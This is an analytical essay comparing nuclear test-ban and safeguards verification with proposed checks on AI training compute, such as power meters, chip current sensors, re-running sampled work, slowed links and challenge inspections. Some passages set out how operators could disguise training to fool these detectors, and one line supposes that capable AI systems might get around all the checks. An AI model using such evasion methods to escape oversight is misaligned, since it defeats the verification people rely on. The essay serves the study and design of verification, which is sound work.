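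The American claim is physically possible. By the National Research Council's formula for small explosions in rock like that at Lop Nur, China's test site, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 20 tonnes. The council estimates that testing in a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a muffled test of 400 to 800 tonnes could have produced a signal of that size. But nobody has tried a muffled nuclear test in hard rock, and a small earthquake or a chemical explosion could also have produced the signal. By the council's figures, about 370 seismic events of that size or larger occur worldwide every day.

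Independent evidence has not settled the question. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found that the signal's P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as in an explosion, but that an earthquake recorded by only one good station can look the same. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in the images. In October 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* described the American accusations against China and Russia as unconfirmed.

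The United States repeated the accusation on 30 September 2026, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for warheads, announced an underground chemical explosion in Nevada. The experiment will help scientists detect muffled tests, according to NNSA (2026). A few days later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites.

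### What makes a nuclear explosion detectable

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion because it is brief, it unavoidably releases energy, few innocent events look like it, and sensors outside the country where it occurs can pick it up.

The explosion is over in about a millionth of a second, so its waves have a sharp beginning that stations can time. Detection depends on this speed as well as on the amount of energy. A forbidden training run on 130 H100s would use about 390 megawatt-hours of electricity in 90 days, equal to the energy of a third of a kiloton of TNT. The network would very probably detect that much energy if it were released underground in an instant, because it would cause a seismic event of about magnitude 4, but over three months it is ordinary electricity use.

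A tester can muffle the explosion or build a smaller bomb, but any nuclear explosion produces heat, a shock and radioactive products. Reducing the yield also reduces what the designers can learn, so making a test harder to detect usually makes it less useful.

Earthquakes and mine blasts of a kiloton or more are easy to tell apart from nuclear tests, because earthquakes produce different seismic waves and mines fire their charges in sequence. The treaty also invites governments to report chemical explosions above 300 tonnes. Telling tests apart from other events is a serious problem only at small sizes, as in the dispute over the 2020 event.

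The signals also cross borders, so other countries can detect a test without the testing country's cooperation. P waves weaken little between about 2,500 and 9,000 kilometres from their source, and the wind carries xenon into other countries. North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts none of the network's stations, but stations abroad recorded all six of its declared tests.

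## Verifying what chips are used for

A large training run has almost none of the features that make a nuclear explosion easy to detect. A forbidden run on 130 H100s lasts 90 days instead of an instant, and its power use and heat resemble those of the millions of chips used every day to answer customers' questions. The run produces a file of numbers, which for a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card. It releases no radioactive gas that could drift across a border and alert other countries.

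*Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides ten possible checks into remote observation, checks that need the host country's permission, and checks that depend on rules about the hardware. The International Monitoring System for nuclear tests uses only remote observation. AI proposals rely mostly on the other two kinds of check, because remote observation can show where a data centre is but rarely what its chips are doing.

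### What outsiders can observe

Satellite images and electricity data can reveal a large site, but the best outside clue to what its chips are doing is a regular rise and fall in power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then pause to exchange results before any of them can start the next step, so the whole site's power use drops and recovers with every step. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power falling by about 30 percent during each exchange. Chips that serve customers handle different requests at different moments, so the changes in their power use largely cancel out.

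The power swings from AI training are strong enough to worry grid operators. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements from large H100 systems whose swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) reports changes of up to 194 megawatts per second in a power trace derived from an H100 training job, far faster than ordinary generators can follow. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid, issued its most serious level of alert about large computing loads. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that the alert followed significant oscillations and events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load dropped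 off the grid within seconds.

A grid operator could therefore notice some large training runs. A foreign government would find this much harder because it would need instruments on the same grid, and the American and Chinese grids are separate. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, has called for high-resolution meters at each large site as well as on the lines that feed it. This suggests that even domestic operators cannot always trace a power swing to one building.

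The power swings are also smallest for the small runs that matter under a low ceiling. By Ko and Zhu's figure, 100,000 H100s at full power would produce swings of about 21 megawatts, while the 130 H100s that could break the MIRI ceiling would produce swings of about 27 kilowatts, roughly the power used by a dozen electric kettles.

Companies are meanwhile removing the rhythm in training's power draw for ordinary engineering reasons. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips filler calculations during each pause, which completely removed the pulses on a large training cluster. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack, with batteries and capacitors that spread millisecond jumps over thirty seconds or more. Covering a 21-megawatt dip for a third of a second takes only about 2 kilowatt-hours, roughly what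 an oven uses in an hour, although the equipment has to deliver it very fast. Slower changes are harder to smooth, and *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that batteries alone have difficulty smoothing them at sites of hundreds of megawatts.

E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that NERC was preparing to draft standards for large AI sites. If regulators require these sites to smooth their power draw, the best outside sign of training will disappear, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Test-ban monitoring would face a similar problem if safety rules required everyone to muffle their explosions.

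### Power meters inside the fence

Inspectors with access to a site could measure its power directly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data centre's supply could reveal training. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated one, using Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of inference. Their program searches five minutes of readings for a steady rhythm, even if its speed drifts, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. When the operator made no effort to hide training, the program detected at least 96 percent of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

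The researchers then tried eight disguises. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, worked well. At its strongest it hid 73 percent of the five-minute periods, yet the program still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. It would have missed nearly all the rest even with more time. With this disguise, a small test model needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. If that penalty held for larger models, a state with 130 H100s would need about 174 days for its forbidden run instead of 90.

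These results apply to a data centre that mostly does training. Even in the most diluted test, the main run used a fifth of the chips' power, whereas a forbidden run on 130 chips in a data centre of 100,000 would use about a thousandth. The meter also cannot show how large a run is, so it could not distinguish a permitted run of 10²³ FLOP from a banned one. Other work with a regular cycle can set off the alarm. A large enough battery could flatten the rhythm entirely, though inspectors could put a second meter between the battery and the chips.

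A clamp around the cable that feeds a single chip gives a much clearer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by one NVIDIA H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not among its training examples. Training stands out mainly because the current dips briefly when the chip updates the weights, a step limited by memory speed.

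Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Once trained on other disguises, the software detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. In the fourth, the chip mostly did inference and occasionally updated a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The software detected this only 48 to 88 percent of the time. The researchers then added a rule that searched for the dip itself, which raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent.

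Software of this kind needs examples of training, and training disguised in a new way may not resemble any of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tests software that uses examples of the declared work instead. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record its current while it does only that, and the software later raises an alarm at anything different. On one H200, the software caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

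The weak point is the original recording. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the recording session themselves, much as American and Soviet teams each measured the test explosions of 1988.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would also produce about 270,000 a day. The rate is rough because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could compare chips that share a job, but they could not investigate hundreds of thousands of alarms one by one.

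### Why energy does not reveal the amount of computation

Since every operation uses energy, inspectors might hope to read the size of a run from the electricity bill. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation an operator could hide this way. In simplified notation, their energy limit is

hidden operations ≤ (D × (e_max − e_min) + S) ÷ e_hidden.

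D is the number of declared operations, e_max and e_min are the most and least energy each might use, S is the uncertainty about energy spent on other things such as idling, and e_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose a declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy and a hidden one can use as little as 0.5. An operator who declares 100 operations and runs them efficiently uses 100 units, but inspectors must accept any reading up to 150. The remaining 50 units would be enough for 100 hidden operations, if the chips had time to do them.

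The range is wide because the energy per operation depends on the numbers a chip multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. From measurements on NVIDIA A100s, the researchers calculated that hidden work could in the worst case reach 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. It can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a less precise, faster format. With a schedule designed to match the energy of honest work, they could hide at least 41 percent. When inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent.

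Even 5.9 percent is a lot of computing at a large site. If H100s behaved like A100s, a data centre with 100,000 of them could hide the work of 5,900 chips, which would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. The plutonium plant in the earlier example had the same problem, because a 1 percent error in 8 tonnes was enough plutonium for several bombs.

### Re-running the declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more complete check, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This is a material balance with chip-hours in place of kilograms. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 90,000 H100-days in 90 days, so to rule out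 such a run its operator would have to account for at least 87 percent of them. An operator with 100,000 H100s would have to account for at least 99.87 percent.

Inspectors would check the register by repeating a random sample of the work. For inference, this could work as follows:

1. The operator declares which models its chips will run.
2. Taps on the network cables copy everything that enters and leaves the servers. A computer turns each piece of traffic into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if even one character of the original changes.
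3. The fingerprints leave the building, but the traffic stays inside.
4. Inspectors later choose some fingerprints at random. The operator supplies the original request and the model, and a separate computer in a sealed room repeats the calculation.
5. If the new output has the same fingerprint, the declared model produced the original.

Inspectors can use a sample as small as the one for counting chips. A forbidden run would need 0.13 percent of a 100,000-chip data centre. If inspectors re-run about 2,300 randomly chosen, equal-sized pieces of the recorded work and all the results match, they can be 95 percent confident that less than that share of the record was false.

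A match proves that the declared work took place, but the same chips might also have done other work. Inspectors therefore have to estimate how much chip time the declared work needed and check that no cable bypassed the taps. Exact matches are also difficult because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then changes the result slightly. Inspectors have to tolerate these honest differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that tolerance.

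Re-running also requires a computer that holds the developer's weights and its customers' requests, the two things companies most want to protect. Scher and Thiergart propose doing it in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Neither American nor Chinese officials would trust the other country's processors with such data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for recording the traffic without a processor that both sides trust, using network taps, some of them passive. A passive tap on an optical fibre splits the light, so each side can process a copy of the traffic on its own equipment and compare the results.

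Engineers have started to build these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a single rack of H200s, still far from a data centre with thousands of racks. Amodo sells expertise in this field and is naturally optimistic about it. Lucid Computing operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of test because the attacks are independent and the failures are published.

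Training is harder to re-run than inference because one calculation spans the whole cluster. Under the usual proposal, the developer regularly saves the weights and a record of the data used, so that inspectors can retrain from one saved version to the next and compare the results. They would need roughly as many chips as the original run used, for as long as that stretch of training took. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed this kind of replay as needing research and development.

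### Slow connections and reinforcement learning

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical rather than detect them. During pre-training, chips exchange adjustments to all the model's weights at every step, whereas a model answering questions only needs to send and receive text. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups of, in Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips. The RAND researchers proposed building a similar limit into the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart's method requires physical access but no access to code, and they think it would take only minor changes to existing technology.

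Serving text takes far less bandwidth than training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack needs only about 100 kilobytes a second to serve text at current rates. At that speed, a single uncompressed exchange of training results for a model with 70 billion weights would take 16 days. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers can compress the exchanges and make them less often, as they do when they train over the internet. Limiting racks to that speed would also disrupt video services, which need much faster connections.

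One rack of recent chips could reach a ceiling as low as MIRI's by itself, no matter how slow its links to other racks. Reinforcement learning weakens the bandwidth test at any ceiling, because most of the computing can go into the model's attempts at tasks, which are ordinary inference. Some chips adjust the weights only after another program has scored the attempts. The attempts and scores are mostly text, which passes easily through a slow connection. The chips that produce the attempts also don't compute weight updates or pause together at every step, so a power meter would correctly record them as doing inference. Neither of the two clamp tests included reinforcement learning.

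*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the checks that exist as prototypes would hardly slow this kind of training. Stricter checks might delay it by at least a year. These include accounting for nearly all of the chips' computing, erasing their memory every few minutes, and re-running outputs with almost no tolerance for differences. According to a later note in the essay, engineers may be better able to develop such measures at short notice than the essay first suggested, but AI systems capable of inventing new training methods might find ways around all of them.

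The stricter checks rely on the fact that a model in training keeps changing, so the chips that run it must keep receiving new weights. If inspectors can confirm that every output came from the declared model, and that the model stayed the same, they no longer need to tell training from inference by traffic or power use. Re-running outputs therefore becomes more important as reinforcement learning grows, even though this check exposes the most secrets.

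The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but it doesn't specify whether the computation a model uses to attempt tasks during that training counts towards the limits. If it is exempt, a developer could keep most of its computing outside the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models.

If finished models can do AI research, checking for training would also miss that research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan every request and answer for forbidden research. Inspectors would then be monitoring what people ask, which is much more intrusive than metering power. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could have high confidence in the scan only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

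### Records on the chip and chips without power

Chips already measure their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that uses these readings to detect training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that its accuracy averaged 98 percent across many ways of disguising training but fell to 43 percent on the hardest one. The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores instead giving chips timed calculations and memory tasks, whose results give some indication of how busy a chip is.

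A more secure record would need extra hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a protected processor beside each AI chip, in an enclosure that would destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory for inspectors to compare with the declared work. In 2024 they thought one version might take less than two years to design and test. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected strong versions to take another two to five years.

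The MIRI draft's fallback is to switch the chips off. An ordinary power meter is enough to confirm this, and the check reveals no secrets. The table compares the methods.

| Check | What a good result shows | Main cost | Secrets at risk | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's supply | No large, synchronised training run | One secured meter per site | When and how hard the site works | Simulations |
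| Clamp on each chip | The chip behaves as it did during declared work | A sensor per chip and many alarms | Possibly the model's design | Tests on one H200 |
| Re-running samples | The declared model produced the recorded outputs | Network taps, stored traffic and spare chips | Weights and customers' data | Pilot on one rack |
| Slow connections | The groups cannot easily pre-train a large model together | Lost uses that need fast links | Very little | Small changes to existing equipment |
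| Protected on-chip records | What the chip calculated | New or modified chips | Whatever the record contains | Years of development |
| Switching chips off | No computation at all | Every service the chips provided | None | Available now |

The checks that prove the most about what an active chip is doing also reveal the most confidential information. Daley makes a related argument in War on the Rocks, that verification problems make one another worse. Each extra assurance may reveal something of strategic value, and measures to protect secrets leave doubts that opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. The design of a sealed room for re-running work therefore matters as much politically as technically.

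### Test-ban ceiling, safeguards-style checks

The MIRI draft largely fits the common description of AI proposals as taking their ceiling from nuclear test bans and their verification from IAEA safeguards, though it also borrows from other places. The 1974 treaty is a precedent for the numerical limit in Article IV. Scher and colleagues compare Article VII, on checking how owners use chips, to safeguards. They point to the IAEA's cameras, seals and sensors, and cite no test ban or seismic network for that article.

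Article VII goes further than the IAEA usually does by requiring continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. The IAEA makes about 2,900 visits a year, and Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which is about four visits per facility. The IAEA inspects around the clock only at a few plants that handle large amounts of plutonium. Scher and colleagues take their examples of permanent inspection mainly from American domestic law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies cannot slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site. These inspectors work for the government of the country they inspect. Under the INF Treaty, foreign inspectors stayed at missile factories for years, but only at the gates. Scher and colleagues accept that the equivalent at a data centre,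 measuring power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter, would provide only some clues.

Permanent presence would also take a large staff. Two inspectors at each of 5,000 sites would be 10,000 people, while the IAEA has a few hundred inspectors. The draft would replace some on-site inspectors with cameras and automatic checks, and allow foreigners less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres.

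Nuclear safeguards inspectors can be present less often than chip inspectors would need to be, because nuclear material retains evidence of what happened to it. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, much as the same chips can run a model or train one. But an operator who secretly made weapon-grade uranium would have to store or move it, and particles of it could stay on surfaces for years. A chip's memory can be overwritten in seconds, so an inspector who arrives the next day can't tell how the chip was used the previous night unless something recorded it at the time.

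START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, offers a better precedent for such records. During a test flight, a missile sends measurements to the ground by radio. The treaty required each side to share tapes of almost all these data and largely prohibited encryption, so the other side could compare the tapes with signals its own antennas had picked up. Data centres send out no such signal, so taps and power meters on site would have to provide the independent record.

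A nuclear test ban is the closest model for verifying declared training runs. A 1990 protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give advance notice of tests and let each side measure the other's largest tests on site. Article IV of the MIRI draft similarly combines advance disclosure of monitored training runs with American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

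AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with this kind of access could make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That may be true of a run that fills a data centre, but a run on 130 chips among 100,000 would be much harder to detect.

Test-ban verification also had a backup that an AI agreement would lack. If Moscow had refused to admit the American measuring teams, seismic stations abroad would still have recorded the explosion, allowing a rough estimate of its yield. If a government expelled inspectors from its data centres, other countries could still monitor the buildings and perhaps some of the electricity use, but they would lose nearly all their evidence about what the chips were doing.

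## Resolving suspicion through inspection

Sensors and power meters can raise a suspicion, but their readings often have more than one possible explanation. Inspectors could not visit the site to settle the dispute over China's alleged 2020 nuclear test, because the 1996 test ban is not in force. Arms control treaties contain several procedures for settling such doubts through on-site inspection. Governments have rarely used them, and some of the reasons would also apply to AI proposals that copy them.

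### Three inspections or seven

In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year to check suspicious tremors. He believed an American negotiator had named a similar figure. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had mentioned eight to ten. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven, and Khrushchev would not go above three.

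Each government's number was a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept. Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 50 tremors went unexplained in a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 percent chance of picking the right one with three visits and 14 percent with seven. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve their chances, but four extra visits would still not have made the check strong.

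The difference in the number of inspections mattered more in domestic politics. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and opponents there thought even seven inspections a year were too few. Khrushchev suspected that inspectors would be spies and felt he had already conceded a lot. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. That summer they gave up on banning underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and banned the rest.

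### How a test-ban inspection would work

Under the 1996 treaty, any member can request an inspection on another member's territory or in places outside any country, such as the high seas. The request must be based on data from the International Monitoring System or technical information from a state's own satellites and sensors, so a defector's story would not be enough by itself. Members should first ask the suspected state for an explanation where possible, but they don't have to. Open Nuclear Network (2024) notes that this consultation step has received far less attention than the sensors or the inspections, which the CTBTO has at least rehearsed.

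The treaty then sets a tight schedule:

1. The organisation's head informs the suspect within 6 hours, and the suspect has 72 hours to explain.
2. The Executive Council, which has 51 members, votes within 96 hours of the request. Approval takes 30 votes.
3. Inspectors arrive in the country within six days of the request.
4. They report on their progress within 25 days of the approval and continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them.
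5. They leave after 60 days, or up to 70 days later if a majority agrees to an extension.

The search area cannot be more than 50 kilometres across. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods, and they need a separate vote before drilling for radioactive samples. Inspections need to happen quickly because aftershocks die away and the xenon decays.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an official American commentary on these rules, describes a long dispute over the voting requirement. Some countries wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. Others wanted a "green light" system, which required a vote in favour. China held out for a two-thirds majority, and a late compromise with the United States set the requirement at 30 votes in favour. This means 22 countries can block an inspection by voting against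 it or abstaining, but no country can block one alone.

The inspectors report what they found and how much access they had, but members judge compliance for themselves, as they do with the sensor data. If a country abuses its right to request inspections, the Council can suspend that right.

### Special inspections and the North Korean refusal

The IAEA can request a special inspection when a state's explanations and routine visits leave questions open, and it can ask to see places the state never declared. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) counts only two uses on the public record. Romania asked for the first in 1992 to clear up secret plutonium experiments under its former dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The request came in May and the agency reported its results in September, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, published in January 1992, counts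 about half a dozen special inspections in the previous 20 years. Carnegie's count probably leaves these out because they did not involve undeclared places.

The second case went badly. Inspectors suspected that two buildings at Yongbyon held nuclear waste, but North Korea had barred them from both, Time reported. The waste would have shown how much plutonium the country had really separated. The IAEA requested a special inspection in February 1993, and its board backed the request. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got the access they requested, and the matter went to the UN Security Council.

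The refusal made the agency reluctant to ask again. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that American officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor. Syria allowed one visit and refused more. In 2010 the IAEA's head of inspections, Herman Nackaerts, said the agency should use special inspections more often and "lower the threshold" for them, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (2010). The board reported Syria to the Security Council the following year without having requested a special inspection. The agency has relied more on the Additional Protocol's short-notice visits, which are less accusatory.

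### A right that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection right of any global treaty. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and the host cannot legally refuse.

No country has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Possible occasions included the repeated use of chemical weapons in Syria after it joined in 2013 and the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Governments instead used fact-finding missions, requests for technical help and written questions. A demand is a public accusation, and if inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent and the accuser would be embarrassed. Andersson Sundén,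 Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspect.

The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, because a government cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But inspections that required no accusation have a much better record. The INF Treaty at first let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites without giving a reason, and both used them regularly.

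### Two designs for AI

Scher and colleagues model the challenge inspections in their draft agreement on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member with credible information about dangerous AI activities could request one. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

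The Council approves inspections by consensus, which is the reverse of the chemical treaty's rule. If the United States and China, its first members, agreed, they could quickly send inspectors into any other member country. But either could block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's, and the draft sets no deadline for the decision. This is a more serious weakness than the 30-vote rule, because these two countries have the most chips and the most reason to suspect each other. Letting an inspection proceed unless both countries opposed it would fix this, but each would then have to accept inspections it could not stop.

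Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a different solution in June 2026. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and recommended a new AI inspectorate with its own monitoring network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with information that companies volunteered. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Countries could still request inspections, and inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites.

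An automatic trigger would avoid the main reason that challenge inspections go unused, but it would also create false alarms. Suppose monitors watch 10,000 large buildings, two of which hide a cluster, and the alarm detects 90 percent of hidden clusters. If it also goes off at 1 percent of the other buildings each year, inspectors would make about 100 fruitless visits for every two useful ones. A country with half the buildings would reach MIRI's limit of 20 inspections in about five months. A government could also set off alarms on purpose to use up the quota.

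Frequent visits that found nothing might still help by making inspections routine. The harder problem is choosing how sensitive the alarm should be, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. A more sensitive alarm would bring in more foreign inspectors, so negotiators could repeat the argument over three or seven inspections in statistical terms. The alarm would also depend partly on grid data that the suspected government controls.

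Inspections would also be hard to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Why access that reassures can also threaten

Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a general theory on the fear of exposing such weakness. A state will sign only if it can see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access may show the rival's weak points, which an enemy could use in a war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both would like to stop arming. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms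 races between the world wars and in the Cold War.

In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days after UN inspectors reported obstruction. The targets included the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, and American newspapers soon reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on those forces. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing as a precedent for enforcing an AI agreement, but such a precedent would also make a government reluctant to let inspectors in.

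The MIRI draft makes this problem worse in one respect. It gathers chips into declared buildings partly so that other countries could disable them more easily. Scher and colleagues want that threat to deter cheating, but in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States and China would be giving each other a target list.

Daley argues that AI will make inspections both more effective and more intrusive. Better analysis would help inspectors notice violations in power records, satellite images and computer logs, but it would also let them infer more about matters the agreement does not cover. A power record taken to rule out a training run might reveal how a company builds its models. Governments would also have to consider what a rival's future software could extract from the records they hand over today.

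Daley's argument does not show that both effects would grow equally. If detection improved faster, inspectors could manage with less access. Much depends on whether inspectors see the raw evidence or only a verdict.

### Ways to show less

Treaties already let an inspected country hide some things. Under the 1996 test ban, the country may protect military and commercial secrets, but if it closes off part of the search area, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this managed access. Under that treaty, the country may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, or let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them.

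Some of these measures would not work for AI. Logging off a computer could erase the evidence of what a chip was doing, though it would not remove traces of nerve gas from a factory. Random selection is better suited to AI. Belfield suggests that inspectors at the largest clusters could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining network taps with checks on computers that have no outside connection, much like the re-running schemes. Later versions might use zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The system would answer much of Daley's worry at declared sites, but it wouldn't help at a secret site, where nobody would have installed the taps.

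Baker is the most optimistic, concluding that if engineers develop secure, private ways to check chips, the remaining exposure would be no worse than governments have already accepted. Nearly every country has told the IAEA where its nuclear energy facilities are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. They also let foreign inspectors get physically close to sensitive equipment.

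The history partly supports this view. Twenty-five years after the dispute over three inspections, the Soviet Union let 30 Americans live beside its missile factory at Votkinsk, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall. But each side could reveal its missile bases because its submarines stayed hidden and could still retaliate after a surprise attack. A country with most of its AI chips in buildings that its rival can locate has no equivalent reserve. Daley similarly argues that some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, which an AI race may not offer.

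### A warehouse that uses too much power

Suppose that utility records and thermal satellite images suggest that a warehouse registered as a cold store draws a steady 1.4 megawatts. That is about what 1,000 H100s would use, enough to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre could draw the same power. Social media posts and suppliers' documents, two of the sources listed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), might narrow the possibilities, but only a visit would establish what the warehouse contains.

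The table applies each procedure to the warehouse, assuming that a forbidden run starts on the day of the request. Times in the last two columns are measured from that day.

| Procedure | Who must agree | When the owner could learn of it | When inspectors get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 test ban | 30 of 51 Council members, within 4 days | Within 6 hours | Around day 6 |
| IAEA special inspection | The host, or the board if the host objects; no deadline | When the agency first asks | Unknown; North Korea never let them in |
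| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Nobody, unless 31 of 41 council members object within 12 hours | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | Around day 6 at the latest, if they land within a day or so |
| MIRI draft | Both the United States and China; no deadline | When the Council decides, or earlier if the requester asks for an explanation | 1 day after the decision |
| Automatic trigger | Nobody, once the alarm goes off | Not specified | Not specified |

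The test-ban procedure's six days would be fast enough for a nuclear test, because the host cannot move the test site. One large lorry, however, could carry the 1,000 chips, which would fit into about 125 servers weighing some 16 tonnes in total. The owner would have several days to empty the building, and inspectors would find large transformers, cooling equipment and empty racks, which would be suspicious but not proof. The chemical treaty deals with this better because the host must start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. Even so, the owner might have most of a day to move the chips unseen.

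The MIRI draft would leave the least time for this, if officials were already nearby when the Council announced its decision. If the warehouse were in Malaysia and both powers agreed at once, inspectors could be inside on the second day. If the requesting country first asked for an explanation, the host could take up to five days to reply, and the run would be about 40 percent finished. If the warehouse were in China and the United States requested the inspection, China would have to vote for it.

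Once inside, inspectors would have a fairly simple job if the chips were still there. More than 16 undeclared H100s would break the agreement whatever they were doing, so inspectors would not need to read any software or prove what the chips had computed, which is much harder than finding them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as possible now, though labour-intensive. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind, in which inspectors test hardware to destruction and look for active deception, is not yet feasible.

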